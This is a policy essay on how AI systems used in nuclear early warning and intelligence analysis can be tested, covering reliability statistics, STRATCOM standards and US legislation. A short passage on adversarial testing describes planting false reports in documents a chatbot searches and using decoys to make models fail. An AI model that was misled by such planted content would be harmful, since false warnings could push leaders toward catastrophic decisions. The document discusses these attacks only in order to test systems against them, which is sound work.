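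Governments have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but those promises do not determine what the humans could find out before deciding. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the most important dangers come from people and machines working together, above all from unchecked automation bias, a danger that adding a person to the process does not remove.

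Falcone and colleagues open with a fictional sergeant who has less than two minutes to assess a warning. New software has made the raw sensor data inaccessible, so he can only accept the result or worry about it. In November 1979, direct access to sensor data let real officers quickly reject NORAD's false display.

The table assumes that staff have about eight minutes, the time allowed for assessment in the rough calculation above.

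| Question | Can staff answer it in time? | What they need beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Does the alarm match the satellite data? | Yes, in about a minute | A direct feed that bypasses the AI model |
| Has radar detected the missiles too? | Only if they are already within its view | A separate radar feed |
| Is this a rocket launch that another country announced? | Yes | Launch notices on the crew's own system |
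| Did the model mistake a fuel tanker for a launcher? | For a few images | The original images and a trained analyst on duty |
| Did two reports of preparations come from one source? | Only if someone has already traced them | A provenance record |
| Does the rival intend to attack? | No | Days of collection, and even then the answer is a judgement |

In the minutes after a launch warning, a person can often check whether missiles are in flight, but cannot verify a week of AI-assisted analysis of a rival's intentions. If checking a claim against its sources takes three minutes, one officer could check two claims before the president joined the conference. Analysts therefore have to decide in advance which claims a warning depends on and check them while there is still time. The briefer should tell the president which claims no person has checked.

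## What testing can and cannot prove

Warning software has to be evaluated beforehand, because an officer with two minutes to judge a warning has no time to find out whether the software is reliable. Testers can measure how often a model finds launchers in radar images by collecting thousands of images and having people check them. But there are no examples of preparations for a nuclear attack, so testers cannot measure how often the model would recognise them.

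### Requirements for missile warning and launch links

STRATCOM's 2011 missile-warning instruction requires strategic warning to be "timely, accurate, continuous, unambiguous". Hayes reports no numerical limit on false warnings in the released text. He also considers the demand for unambiguous information unrealistic, because real information is usually degraded.

Some of the numbers STRATCOM did release concern coverage. It grades infrared or radar warning green when the sensors cover at least 75 percent of a threat area, yellow when they cover at least 25 percent, and red below that. A green grade can therefore leave up to a quarter of the area uncovered, and it doesn't measure how often the sensors report a launch that didn't happen.

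The instruction's definitions of error are more useful for AI. For regional missile warning, STRATCOM lists four:

- A false report describes an event that never occurred or did not meet the criteria for release.
- A mission failure is a real event that met the criteria and that no operator reported.
- A double release gives one missile two track numbers.
- Mistyping puts a missile in the wrong category.

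An agency could score an AI tool in the same way. In the garrison case, the tanker labelled "launcher" would be a false report, and the two launchers under the trees would be mission failures. A launcher counted twice because the software failed to match two sightings of it would be a double release.

STRATCOM can test launch detection on real launches. Hayes cites 6 to 20 missiles as typical for an uneventful shift at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado. Even one such shift a day would provide more than 2,000 test cases a year, though none has been a nuclear attack.

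A second instruction, from 2020, shows how much STRATCOM demands when it can test something repeatedly. It covers nuclear weapons, their crews and the links that carry launch orders, but not missile warning. As Hayes (2026) explains in *ANALYSIS OF USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, the armed services must run enough tests each year to detect a given decline in a weapon's reliability at a set level of confidence. If they run too few, they must request a waiver and estimate how large a decline they could still detect. They must also record the cause of each failed test and which results they excluded, in enough detail for a reader to reproduce their figures. Radio links between airborne command posts and missile silos are graded green at 99 percent connectivity over a year and red below 96 percent.

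STRATCOM redacted the number of tests its instruction requires. The instruction also lacks measures for AI, such as false-positive rates and resistance to deception, although Hayes notes that STRATCOM may have revised it since.

Hayes doubts that even the existing grades predict much about wartime. He draws on a 1987 analysis by Ashton Carter, later defense secretary, who argued that a single percentage would mean little because connectivity would change from minute to minute during an attack, as aircraft moved out of range and generators ran out of fuel. This is a good reason not to read 99 percent as a forecast. The tests are still worth running, since a link that often fails in peacetime is unlikely to do better under attack.

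### The one-in-a-million limit on accidental detonation

Some of the strictest published limits in the nuclear field concern accidental detonation. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, the probability of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions. In an accident, such as a plane crash, the limit is one in a million. Both limits apply before the weapon receives the signals that enable it.

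These figures could not have come from counting accidents because, as Weaver explains in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, too few weapons had been in accidents to support any statistics. In 1961 a bomber broke up over North Carolina, and the crash damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on one of its bombs, leaving a single switch to prevent an explosion. Engineers at Sandia, the nuclear laboratory where Weaver works, later examined what fire did to circuit boards and switches and found that the parts behaved unpredictably.

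They responded with a new design in which a barrier keeps electrical energy away from the parts that cause detonation. A switch in the barrier opens only for a complex signal that is extremely unlikely to occur in an accident. Another part melts at a known temperature and disables the weapon before heat can breach the barrier. Two independent safety subsystems that each fail once in a thousand accidents together meet the one-in-a-million limit. Weaver cautions that independence becomes harder to achieve as designs grow more complex.

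The one-in-a-million figure is not a suitable target for AI warning, because it applies to each accident, and accidents are rare, whereas a warning system makes judgements all the time. A system that made one judgement a minute, with a false-positive rate of one in a million, would raise a false alarm about every two years. A weapon is also safe when it does nothing, while a warning system that does nothing may have missed an attack. Engineers can measure the temperature at which a part melts, but an image model has no comparable property that ensures it will fail harmlessly when it is shown an unfamiliar launcher.

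The method behind the figure is more useful than the figure itself. Weaver suggests building more fail-safe features into command and control to reduce false positives without blocking genuine messages. One such feature would be a simple lock that prevents software from reporting a missile attack until two kinds of sensor have detected one.

### How many error-free trials a claim needs

Suppose a system has the same probability p of making an error in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no errors in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Testers who have seen none can ask how large p could be and still produce a clean result 5 percent of the time:

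$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. This value of p is the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate. A system with a higher error rate would have passed the same test less than 5 percent of the time.

| Claim, at 95 percent confidence | Evidence needed, with no errors |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity of at least 95 percent | 59 real events |
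| Sensitivity of at least 99 percent | 299 real events |
| False-positive rate below 0.1 percent | About 3,000 harmless cases |
| False-positive rate below one in a million | About 3 million harmless cases |
| Fewer than one false national alert a decade | About 30 years |

The last row applies the same reasoning to a rate over time. If false alerts occur at a rate of λ per year, the chance of none in T years is e^(−λT), which falls to 5 percent when λT is about 3. For a rate of 0.1 per year, T is about 30 years.

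If the system misses one event, testers need 93 real events instead of 59 to support a claim of 95 percent sensitivity. One false national alert raises the required 30 years to about 47. A record without false alerts means little unless sensitivity has also been tested.

According to Hayes, Gen. John Hyten, a former head of STRATCOM, told Congress in 2019 that he had never lost connectivity with the nuclear force in 27 months, though he also said he could not really explain why the system worked so well. Taken alone, 27 months without a failure rules out only rates above about 1.3 failures a year.

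The trials must also be representative and independent, which is hard to achieve with satellite images. Three million harmless images might come from 3,000 nights, with 1,000 images from each. Pictures from one night share the same weather, sensor settings and military activity, so a model that gets one of them right will probably get others right too. Statisticians correct for this by calculating an effective number of trials:

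$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here m is the number of images in each group, and ρ measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If ρ is only 0.1, the three million images provide about as much information as 30,000 independent ones. The upper bound on the error rate is then roughly one in 10,000, a hundred times higher than the tester might have claimed.

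### Why testers cannot confirm ultra-reliable software

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli apply this kind of arithmetic to aircraft and other systems whose failure can kill people. A common requirement is a failure probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, testers running one copy of the software would wait an average of 1.14 million years for its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years.

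Even if developers fix each fault they find and extrapolate the improvement, testing can still take impractically long. Butler and Finelli tried this extrapolation on data from an earlier experiment. Removing six faults had cut one program's failure probability from 98 percent per input to less than 0.1 percent. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target once 23 faults were removed, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

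They also reject running several separately written programs and letting them vote. Voting reaches such low failure rates only if the programs fail independently, and confirming that would take the same impossible amount of testing. Language models from different companies often share errors, so the objection applies to them as well.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, two specialists in software reliability, reached a similar conclusion in the 1990s by asking what a clean record implies about the future. If testers begin by treating every failure rate as equally plausible, and the system then runs for T years without failing, the probability that it runs for another s years is

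$$\frac{T}{T+s}$$

So a system that has run for three years without failure has a 50 percent chance of running three more without one, and a 23 percent chance of running ten more. Testers who already have strong evidence about the design can justify higher estimates. Weapon engineers have such evidence about a part that melts at a known temperature, but developers of a large neural network have nothing similar.

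### Replies to the argument

Strategic warning avoids part of this problem because it is slow. A flight computer may process ten inputs a second, which gives it 360,000 chances to fail in ten hours, while a program that assesses a missile brigade once a day has one chance a day. Butler and Finelli accept that testing such a slow program is feasible if it can run much faster than real time. At a tenth of a second per test, a program with one input a day would need 1.3 years of testing to show that it meets the one-in-a-billion target.

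However, the test would use about 420 million inputs, which is more than a million years of daily intelligence on one brigade. Someone would have to invent nearly all of it and decide the correct answer for each day. Faster computers do not help, because testers lack realistic cases.

In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, written for Britain's defence laboratory, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Because quantification isn't always practical, standards are unlikely to require it, so developers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Similarly, an agency using AI analysis can and should report internally how often its model misses a launcher, even though it can't give such a figure for how well the model recognises an attack.

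An analysis tool may also need less reliability than a flight computer, because people review its output. Suppose an agency wants fewer than one false national alert a decade, and its reviewers stop 90 percent of false alerts. The software could then raise one false alert a year, and three years without any would be evidence that it meets that limit. But the agency would also have to measure the share of false alerts that reviewers stop, and reviewers who trust the machine too much will stop far fewer than 90 percent.

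Engineers can also pair a complicated program, A, with a second one, B, that is simple enough to have no faults at all. If B can block any false warning from A, then

$$P(\text{both fail})\le P(\text{A fails in a given case})\times P(\text{B contains a fault})$$

Engineers can multiply A's failure rate by the probability that B has a fault, because whether B has a fault doesn't depend on the case it is given. If A fails once in 10,000 cases and engineers think there is a 1 percent chance that B has a fault, the probability that both fail on the same case is at most one in a million. The 1 percent is a judgement, and engineers who misunderstood the task when they tested A may have made the same mistake with B.

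For missile warning, B might be a short program that checks whether the satellite and radar feeds each contain a detection. No simple program can check whether a rival intends to attack, so this method is of little use for strategic warning.

### Tests on stored data

An agency can still learn a lot by testing in stages, starting with the cheapest, a data audit. Staff trace where the images and labels came from, look for duplicates and have two analysts label the same few hundred images separately. In the garrison case, they might discover that the developers had images from only nine snowy nights, or that two pictures of one launcher, taken seconds apart, were split between the training set and the test set. An audit will not reveal a dummy launcher if everyone who labelled it thought it was real.

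Testers then need data that the developers have never used. A random sample from the same collection is a poor choice, because a model can do well by recognising familiar ground, as Shaya's networks did before their accuracy collapsed at new sites. It is better to separate the test data in several ways:

- By time, with training data up to 2024 and test data from 2025. This shows whether the model copes with new equipment and routines.
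- By place, with one whole garrison left out of training.
- By adversary, with training on one country's brigades and testing on another's. This is the harshest test and the nearest substitute for a rival that has changed its behaviour, though a model could fail it and still be useful against the country it knows.

Good results on all of these would still come mostly from peacetime data.

Testers can also replay past crises by giving the system archived reports one day at a time, in the order they arrived. Russia's build-ups near Ukraine in spring 2021 and before the 2022 invasion are a useful pair because only the second led to war. A replay shows how early the system would have raised an alert and how many false alerts it would have raised first.

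Replays of past crises are less trustworthy tests for language models because the training data may include accounts of how the crisis ended. Testers can change names and dates, but a model may still recognise the events. A model trained only on text from before the crisis avoids this problem, but it will usually be older and weaker. There are also few crises to replay. If a system handled 20 of them without an error, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its error rate would still be about 14 percent.

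### Simulated attacks and deliberate deception

Developers have no real nuclear attack between nuclear-armed states to test on, so they have to simulate one. A missile's path, exhaust plume and radar echo are among the easier parts to simulate, because they follow known physical laws and engineers can compare their simulations with real test launches. Engineers can then simulate thousands of large raids to test whether software counts the missiles correctly. But an enemy might use decoys or jamming that the engineers have never seen.

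Launcher movements are harder to simulate. Exercises show how a brigade leaves its garrison, but it might behave differently before a war. There are almost no real examples of the decisions a government would make before a nuclear attack, so the simulation's designers have to guess whether leaders planning one would disperse their launchers and evacuate officials, or do neither to preserve surprise. A model trained on those guesses will learn the designers' theory of the enemy. The KGB may have made the same mistake with some of RYaN's indicators.

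If a model detects all 59 simulated attacks in a test, the result supports 95 percent sensitivity only to the kinds of attack that the simulator produces. If all 59 follow one script with different weather, they are closer to a single trial. To check for this, an agency can have two teams write simulations independently, then develop the model on one team's attacks and test it on the other's. A sharp fall in sensitivity would show that the model had learned the first team's script. A good result would be less conclusive, since both teams may have the same wrong ideas about the enemy.

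Testers can make a simulation more realistic by inserting simulated attack preparations into real data from a quiet week. They can then check whether signs of the preparations still appear in the briefing after the data has been translated, matched and summarised. But the model might detect small differences between real and simulated data instead of the preparations. Testers can guard against that by inserting simulated harmless exercises in the same way and checking that the model does not raise an alert for them.

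The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a workshop of 30 specialists, who thought AI was most useful where the stakes were low, the measures of success were clear and real data were available, and most dangerous where the stakes were high and confirmed data were scarce. By that standard, recognising preparations for a nuclear attack is among the worst tasks to give AI.

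Simulation is much better at exposing a bad system than at proving that a system is good. If a model misses an obvious simulated attack, the agency can reject the model without running more tests.

Adversarial testing, in which a team tries to make the system fail, can find specific weaknesses for developers to fix, but it cannot show that none remain. The team might build dummy launchers, plant false reports among the documents a chatbot searches, or jam a sensor during a trial. It cannot calculate an error rate from the results, because an opponent would choose the attack most likely to work rather than one at random. If the team finds nothing in a week, it may have lacked time or skill. Its report should therefore state how long it worked and how much it knew about the model, so that officials don't mistake a brief, poorly informed attempt for proof of safety.

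### Tests on live data and with crews

In shadow operation, the system runs on live data while testers record and score its outputs, but nobody acts on them. This is the best way to measure false alerts under real conditions. It also exposes problems that stored data can hide, such as late images and clocks set to different time zones. Testers should run the system on computers separate from the operational ones, because simulated data reached NORAD's live display in 1979.

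Scoring alerts is difficult even here. Suppose the system reports that a brigade is preparing to attack, and no attack follows. The alert was probably false, but the rival might have prepared an attack and then changed its mind, and outsiders might never find out. Testers can reduce later arguments by writing down in advance what they must observe to count an alert as correct.

Shadow operation leaves out the people who would use the system, so the agency also needs exercises with a full crew. It can mix known true and false alerts into an exercise and measure which ones reach the final briefing. STRATCOM already prefers end-to-end tests for its weapons. If feasible, a flight test starts with an exercise version of a launch order, so that it also covers the crew. Otherwise, the services may test each phase separately, and Hayes worries that combining the separate results gives false confidence.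 The same concern applies to an AI system. In the garrison case, testing the image model and the tracking software separately would not have shown that a false detection partly offset two missed launchers.

Crews in an exercise usually know that no missiles are coming. STRATCOM's format for regional missile reports has operators say "exercise, exercise, exercise" first when necessary. An agency can test procedures and measure how often officers check the evidence, but it cannot recreate the fear they would feel if they believed an attack was real. Unannounced exercises would be more realistic, but someone might mistake one for a real attack.

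After approval, staff should keep checking the system against cases with known answers. They would need about 150 confirmed launchers to have an 80 percent chance of noticing a drop in sensitivity from 95 to 90 percent. They can also watch for sudden changes in the number of alerts, though these may mean that the enemy's behaviour has changed and the model is working correctly.

Test results apply only to the tested version of a model. Retraining it, changing its alert threshold or connecting a new satellite could alter its errors. STRATCOM's missile-warning instruction offers a precedent by putting one office in control of the system's structure and procedures and using formal boards to review changes. An agency could require a short set of tests after a minor change and a new period of shadow operation after a major one. If it replaces the model every year, no version will accumulate three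 clean years, so the agency will have to keep an older model in service longer or admit that its evidence supports a weaker claim.

### Who tests AI for the Pentagon

The Federation of American Scientists reported in 2025 that participants in its workshop knew of no agreed US guidance or measures for judging proposals to use AI in NC3. Elsewhere the report says that no government guidance exists, but this is less certain because the workshop was unclassified and secret guidance may exist. Participants believed AI was already used in early warning and signals processing. The report says that the United States uses "classic AI", meaning programs with fixed rules, to combine data for tactical warning.

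The clearest public example of testing in intelligence analysis is the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's accreditation of image models. The agency's former chief AI officer argues in The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI* that officials should approve a model only for specific uses, after scoring its accuracy statistically under the conditions of the mission. That is sound advice, since approval to find ships in clear weather doesn't show that a model can find launchers under snow. Image models that were accurate on clean images still became overconfident under cloud, which is evidence against the former official's other claim, that the most accurate AI is the safest.

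Independent testers matter because developers can, even unintentionally, choose test data, thresholds and exclusions that make their system look better than it is. An outside team can write test cases and keep them secret, so developers cannot tune the model to pass. For nuclear warning, the team would also need clearances, access to raw intelligence, and expertise in both missiles and machine learning, and few people have all of these.

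In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's main independent test office to shrink by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. Congress created the office's top post, Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983 so that someone outside the programmes that buy weapons would judge how well the weapons work. Hegseth said the cut would remove duplicated work. The armed services have their own test organisations, so the cut does not show that any particular AI system went untested. But it leaves fewer people outside the services to check their results while the Pentagon is putting AI into more of its intelligence work.

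## Rules in force and proposed requirements

US law now requires the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to write testing standards for their AI systems. But none of the published rules discussed below sets a maximum error rate for AI systems whose findings inform a decision to use nuclear weapons, though classified rules may be stricter. The published rules deal mainly with who gives the launch order, and much less with the analysis a president reads before deciding.

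### Section 1638 and the launch order

Congress stated a policy on AI and nuclear weapons in Section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025, its annual military policy law. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* quotes the central passage, in which Congress says that AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" to carry out the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. According to *Servicemember Quality of Life Improvement and National Defense Authorization Act*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, Congress also said that AI should not undermine nuclear safeguards, affect how weapons function or alter how forces validate messages from their commanders.

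These protections mostly apply after the president has decided. Suppose a chatbot misreads some intercepts, and an agency tells the president that a rival is about to attack. The president orders a strike, officers authenticate the order, and crews launch the missiles by hand. The launch would comply with Section 1638 because people took every action Congress wanted to protect.

Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* describes the section, which the advocacy group helped develop, as allowing AI in early warning and strategic communications. More precisely, Congress did not forbid these uses, and it required no tests or approval for them.

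The wording is also weak. Congress titled the section a "sense of Congress", which expresses an opinion, and wrote "should" instead of the "shall" used in binding rules. The section still has some value, because an administration that wanted automated launch would have to openly depart from a stated policy.

### Testing duties in the 2026 act

In the act for fiscal year 2026, Congress gave officials specific tasks. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) summarises them. These matter most for AI analysis:

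- Section 1512 requires a security and governance policy for all the Pentagon's AI systems, covering dangers such as data poisoning and unauthorised access.
- Section 1513 requires security standards for the AI systems that the Pentagon buys.
- Section 1533 creates a team to write a Pentagon-wide assessment framework, with performance standards and testing procedures.
- Section 6602 tells the intelligence agencies' technology chiefs to identify AI systems that several agencies could reuse.
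- Section 6603 requires policies for testing common uses of AI in intelligence. The tests must cover performance, safety, transparency and several other qualities.

According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that lobbied for some of these provisions, the Section 1533 team must match the depth of assessment to the risk of each use and set up a process for approving uses. The team could therefore put any tool that judges whether a rival is preparing a nuclear attack in the strictest category, but Congress left that choice to the Pentagon.

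The group also describes a duty in Section 6602 to track AI systems' performance, limitations, data sources and continued test results. The Congressional Research Service mentions only reuse under Section 6602 and puts testing standards under Section 6603. The two accounts are compatible, since the Service describes each section in only one sentence. Together, Sections 6602 and 6603 come closer than any other public law to requiring agencies to vet AI analysis of intelligence.

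Reusing a model saves money and lets one agency benefit from another's tests, but it creates two problems for warning. An image model that one agency tested on ships has unknown accuracy on missile launchers. If three agencies use the same model, they may also all report the same error, and the second and third reports would add no evidence. Agencies could reduce this danger by recording which model produced each finding, so that a briefer can see whether agreement among three agencies comes from three separate analyses.

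Some of the firmest prohibitions in the act concern who built a model. Section 1532 bars the Pentagon from using AI from several rival countries or from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, unless the defense secretary grants a waiver. Section 6604 requires guidelines for removing DeepSeek from intelligence systems. These are sensible precautions against models an opponent might control, but they don't restrict the use of an American model that nobody has tested on launchers.

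### Policies that officials can waive

The best-known Pentagon policy on military AI is Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) explains that the directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but has never clearly defined them. The 2023 version also requires a review process for such weapons. A chatbot that drafts an intelligence assessment is not a weapon, so the directive does not cover it, even if an error in the assessment leads someone to use a weapon.

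In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that aims to put the newest commercial models into service within 30 days of their public release. It also lets a board waive requirements not set by statute. Hegseth judged that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect AI.

Thirty days is too short to learn much about rare errors. If a system ran on live data for a month without raising a false national alert, that would show, at 95 percent confidence, only that its false-alert rate was below about 36 a year. People could still use the new model within a month for low-risk work, such as translating routine documents, as long as nobody treated this as approval to use it for nuclear warning.

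The source of a requirement matters because officials can change or waive a testing rule that exists only in Pentagon policy. They cannot waive the duty under Section 1533 to write an assessment framework, but Congress left most of the framework's contents to them, so they may have considerable freedom over any particular test.

Presidential policy is just as easy to change, because a later president can replace it without asking Congress. In October 2024, President Joe Biden's administration issued a framework that barred national security agencies from removing a human from actions critical to informing nuclear decisions. It also barred them from issuing analysis based solely on AI output without a clear warning to the reader. The second rule addresses the kind of report that nearly led to the boarding of the Chinese ship.

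Testing rules also need people to carry them out. Arms Control Today reports that Hegseth halved the staff of the Pentagon's main independent test office in 2025, and that the administration then proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds in its next request. Under Section 1507 of the 2026 act, however, the defense secretary must give Congress a formal certification before eliminating certain teams that simulate cyberattacks during operational tests.

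### The unfinished act for 2027

By 4 December 2026, Congress had not passed the act for fiscal year 2027. The House approved its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The Senate did not debate its own version. A motion to begin debate failed on 14 July with 50 votes in favour and 46 against, short of the 60 needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

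Staff from both chambers have been working on a compromise since September. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, names total spending and the war in Iran as the hardest disputes. Its list of major unresolved issues does not include AI. This is mildly encouraging for the AI provisions, though negotiators can drop a provision without a public fight. The firm considered passage likely, but reported that a senior Democrat doubted President Donald Trump would sign the bill.

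Lawmakers told Jewish Insider in early December that they might attach the act to a stopgap funding bill (*Senate Democrats to present proposal to end Iran war funding*, 2026). On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took the first procedural step towards such a package. He hoped to release a text that weekend, before government funding ran out on 11 December (Richman, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill*, 2026). The House and Senate versions of the act were therefore still proposals.

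The House version would create a programme to report, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon. As MeriTalk describes it, the programme would cover every stage from development to operation and would not be limited to weapons. A false intelligence report written with a chatbot would probably count. The programme would not stop the first such report, but its records could help other commands avoid repeating the error. NORAD had no comparable records before June 1980.

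The Senate Armed Services Committee approved stricter rules in June. According to Arms Control Today, the military would have to:

- let human operators supervise the systems, intervene in their operation and take manual control
- give the operators adequate data for monitoring
- keep records of target selection data and the logic behind it
- have the Pentagon's independent test office check performance in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt
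- record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in a central repository.

The committee would also ban AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". This ban is firmer than Section 1638, but both apply only at the launch stage.

The Senate Armed Services Committee also wanted the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomous weapons. According to the committee's summary, the bill would create a department-wide system for deploying AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) "at scale and speed". Another provision would require the Pentagon to assess how AI affects the skills its personnel need in war. That assessment would matter to a nuclear command because analysts who have stopped reading radar images cannot take over when a model fails.

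### Whether the bills would cover a warning tool

Many of the proposed safeguards apply to systems that choose or recommend targets, so they may not cover AI used only to analyze intelligence. The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill from Sen. Adam Schiff, covers weapon systems that use AI to "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage targets or courses of action". It might cover a model that finds missile launchers for a strike, if the model is part of a weapon system. The same model would probably be exempt if an intelligence agency used it only to count launchers for a strategic warning. Yet mistaking a fuel tanker for a launcher could do more harm in the warning than in the target list.

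The bill's requirements would suit a warning tool well. Operators would see the quality and completeness of the system's data in near real time, which would help a briefer tell a leader where images are missing. Three senior officials would review each design before formal development, and the system would need approval again before entering service. Staff would then monitor it for changes that called for new tests, and trained operators could disable it.

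Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), bases its rules on how dangerous a use is, not on whether the system is a weapon. The "high-consequence" uses in a draft of the bill, the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *SAM AI Bill* (2026), include any that relate to NC3, intelligence support for lethal targeting, and military decision support in time-sensitive operations. A program that merges satellite and radar data for NORAD would clearly qualify. A chatbot that summarises intelligence about a missile brigade might not, because it is outside NC3 and its users may have days to decide. Lawmakers could close this gap by adding "intelligence analysis used to warn of a nuclear attack" to the list.

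Gillibrand also proposed banning AI from nuclear targeting, but the committee left that out. The Office of Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) summarises a third proposal, which would prohibit AI from launching or detonating nuclear weapons and leave the decision solely with the president. Like Section 1638, this proposal would do nothing about false analysis.

The committee approved the full defence bill by 18 votes to 9, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2026). Gillibrand, Sen. Elissa Slotkin and Sen. Mark Kelly voted against it, although the committee had adopted large parts of Kelly's AI proposals. The bill covers the whole military, so the vote is poor evidence of what senators think about its AI rules.

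### What nuclear states have promised

Seven nuclear-armed states have promised some form of human control over nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association has collected their statements and lists none from Israel or North Korea. Some of the promises cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and others also cover the information that leads to it.

| State | Main wording | Does it cover informing the decision? |
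|---|---|---|
| United States | A human in the loop for "informing and executing the President's decisions" (2026) | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions (2022, with the United States and France) | Yes |
| France | The same 2022 commitment, which it noted again in 2026 | Yes |
| Pakistan | Support for human control over "employment decisions", and endorsement of a 2024 summit text that includes "informing" | Yes, through the summit text |
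| China | "Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (2024, with the United States), and human control of relevant weapon systems (2025) | No |
| India | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" (2026) | No |
| Russia | Human judgement plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" (2026, unofficial translation) | Unclear |

Suppose China let an AI system collect the evidence of an American attack, weigh it and write the only assessment that its leaders saw. If a person then decided whether to launch, China would have kept to its 2024 statement with the United States. Britain would have broken its 2022 commitment by doing the same, because that commitment requires a person to take part in every critical step.

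The American wording has also changed. In 2022 the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions. In 2026 the Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop "for informing and executing" those decisions "in all cases". The Arms Control Association treats this as a reaffirmation, and it may be one. The new text could be broader, because it no longer limits the promise to critical actions. It could also be narrower, because one officer reading out a machine's assessment might satisfy it, while the older text required human involvement in each critical action.

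Neither text explains what the human has to do. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of a human in the loop concerned weapons that need an operator to select and authorise specific targets. That definition is hard to apply to a model that sorts images, because there is no target to authorise.

Russia has objected to including terms such as "meaningful human control", "traceability" and "explainability" in international agreements because international law does not define them. Russia is right that the definitions are missing, but negotiators could write them. Without traceability, nobody could tell whether a person had checked the intelligence behind a launch order.

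### Which actions are "critical to informing" a decision?

The phrase could be read so narrowly that the only critical action is the final briefing, which a person already gives, so the promise would change nothing. It could also be read so broadly that a person must take part in everything a machine does with the intelligence, and there would be little point in having the software.

A more workable rule is to treat a machine's finding as critical if removing it would change what the leader hears. In the missile garrison example, the software saw five launchers outside when the average was two and the standard deviation was one. Its score was therefore 3, above the alert threshold of 2.5. Removing any one of the five detections leaves

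$$z=\frac{4-2}{1}=2$$

and there is no alert. All five detections are therefore critical, including the fuel tanker that the model mistook for a launcher. An analyst can open the five images in about five minutes and find the tanker.

This rule needs an addition for cases where there is more evidence than an alert requires. Six detections give a score of 4, and removing one leaves a score of 3, which still triggers an alert. No single detection is then critical, but all six could be wrong for the same reason. Staff should therefore also remove findings in groups, such as everything from one model, satellite or informant. If removing a group eliminates the warning, someone needs to check that group before the warning reaches a leader.

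Removing findings cannot reveal evidence that the software missed, so an analyst would still have to search for innocent explanations. But a government could adopt the rule without a treaty or a new law, and the rule would give "critical to informing" a meaning that staff could apply.

### What experts want added

The Arms Control Association considers the pledges meaningful first steps. As of July 2026, however, it complained that states had no agreed definitions of how they may use AI in nuclear operations, and that the major nuclear powers were not discussing how to put human control into practice or enforce it. In January 2021, a US commission on AI recommended that Washington hold separate talks with Russia and China about AI's effect on crisis stability.

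Such talks could help most with definitions and less with verification. A state can count another's missile silos from space, but it cannot see which program wrote the other's intelligence assessments. States would also be reluctant to reveal their programs, since a rival that understood one could design better decoys. Each country will therefore probably have to set its own rules for the parts of human control that protect a leader from false analysis.

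Shanahan wants governments to assess all the systems and networks that influence nuclear decisions, because the decision is the last step in a process with many interdependent parts. He says such assessments are lacking because the analysis is difficult and there are many unknowns. His proposal is right in principle but has no obvious limit, since weather forecasts and translation programs also feed into that process. An agency could start by reviewing past warnings and exercises, identify the AI outputs their conclusions depended on, and first assess the systems that produced those outputs.

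Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop judged uses of AI by their stakes, their measures of success and the real data available. Applied to nuclear warning, these criteria give quite different answers for different tasks:

- Finding launchers in images has plenty of test cases, and an analyst can check the result. An agency could approve a model for this after measuring how often it errs.
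- Matching a detected launch to another country's advance notice has high stakes, but success is clear and real launches provide test cases. The tool needs strict testing, and the testing is feasible.
- Judging whether a brigade intends to attack has the highest stakes, no clear measure of success and no real cases. An agency should use AI here only to suggest where people should look.

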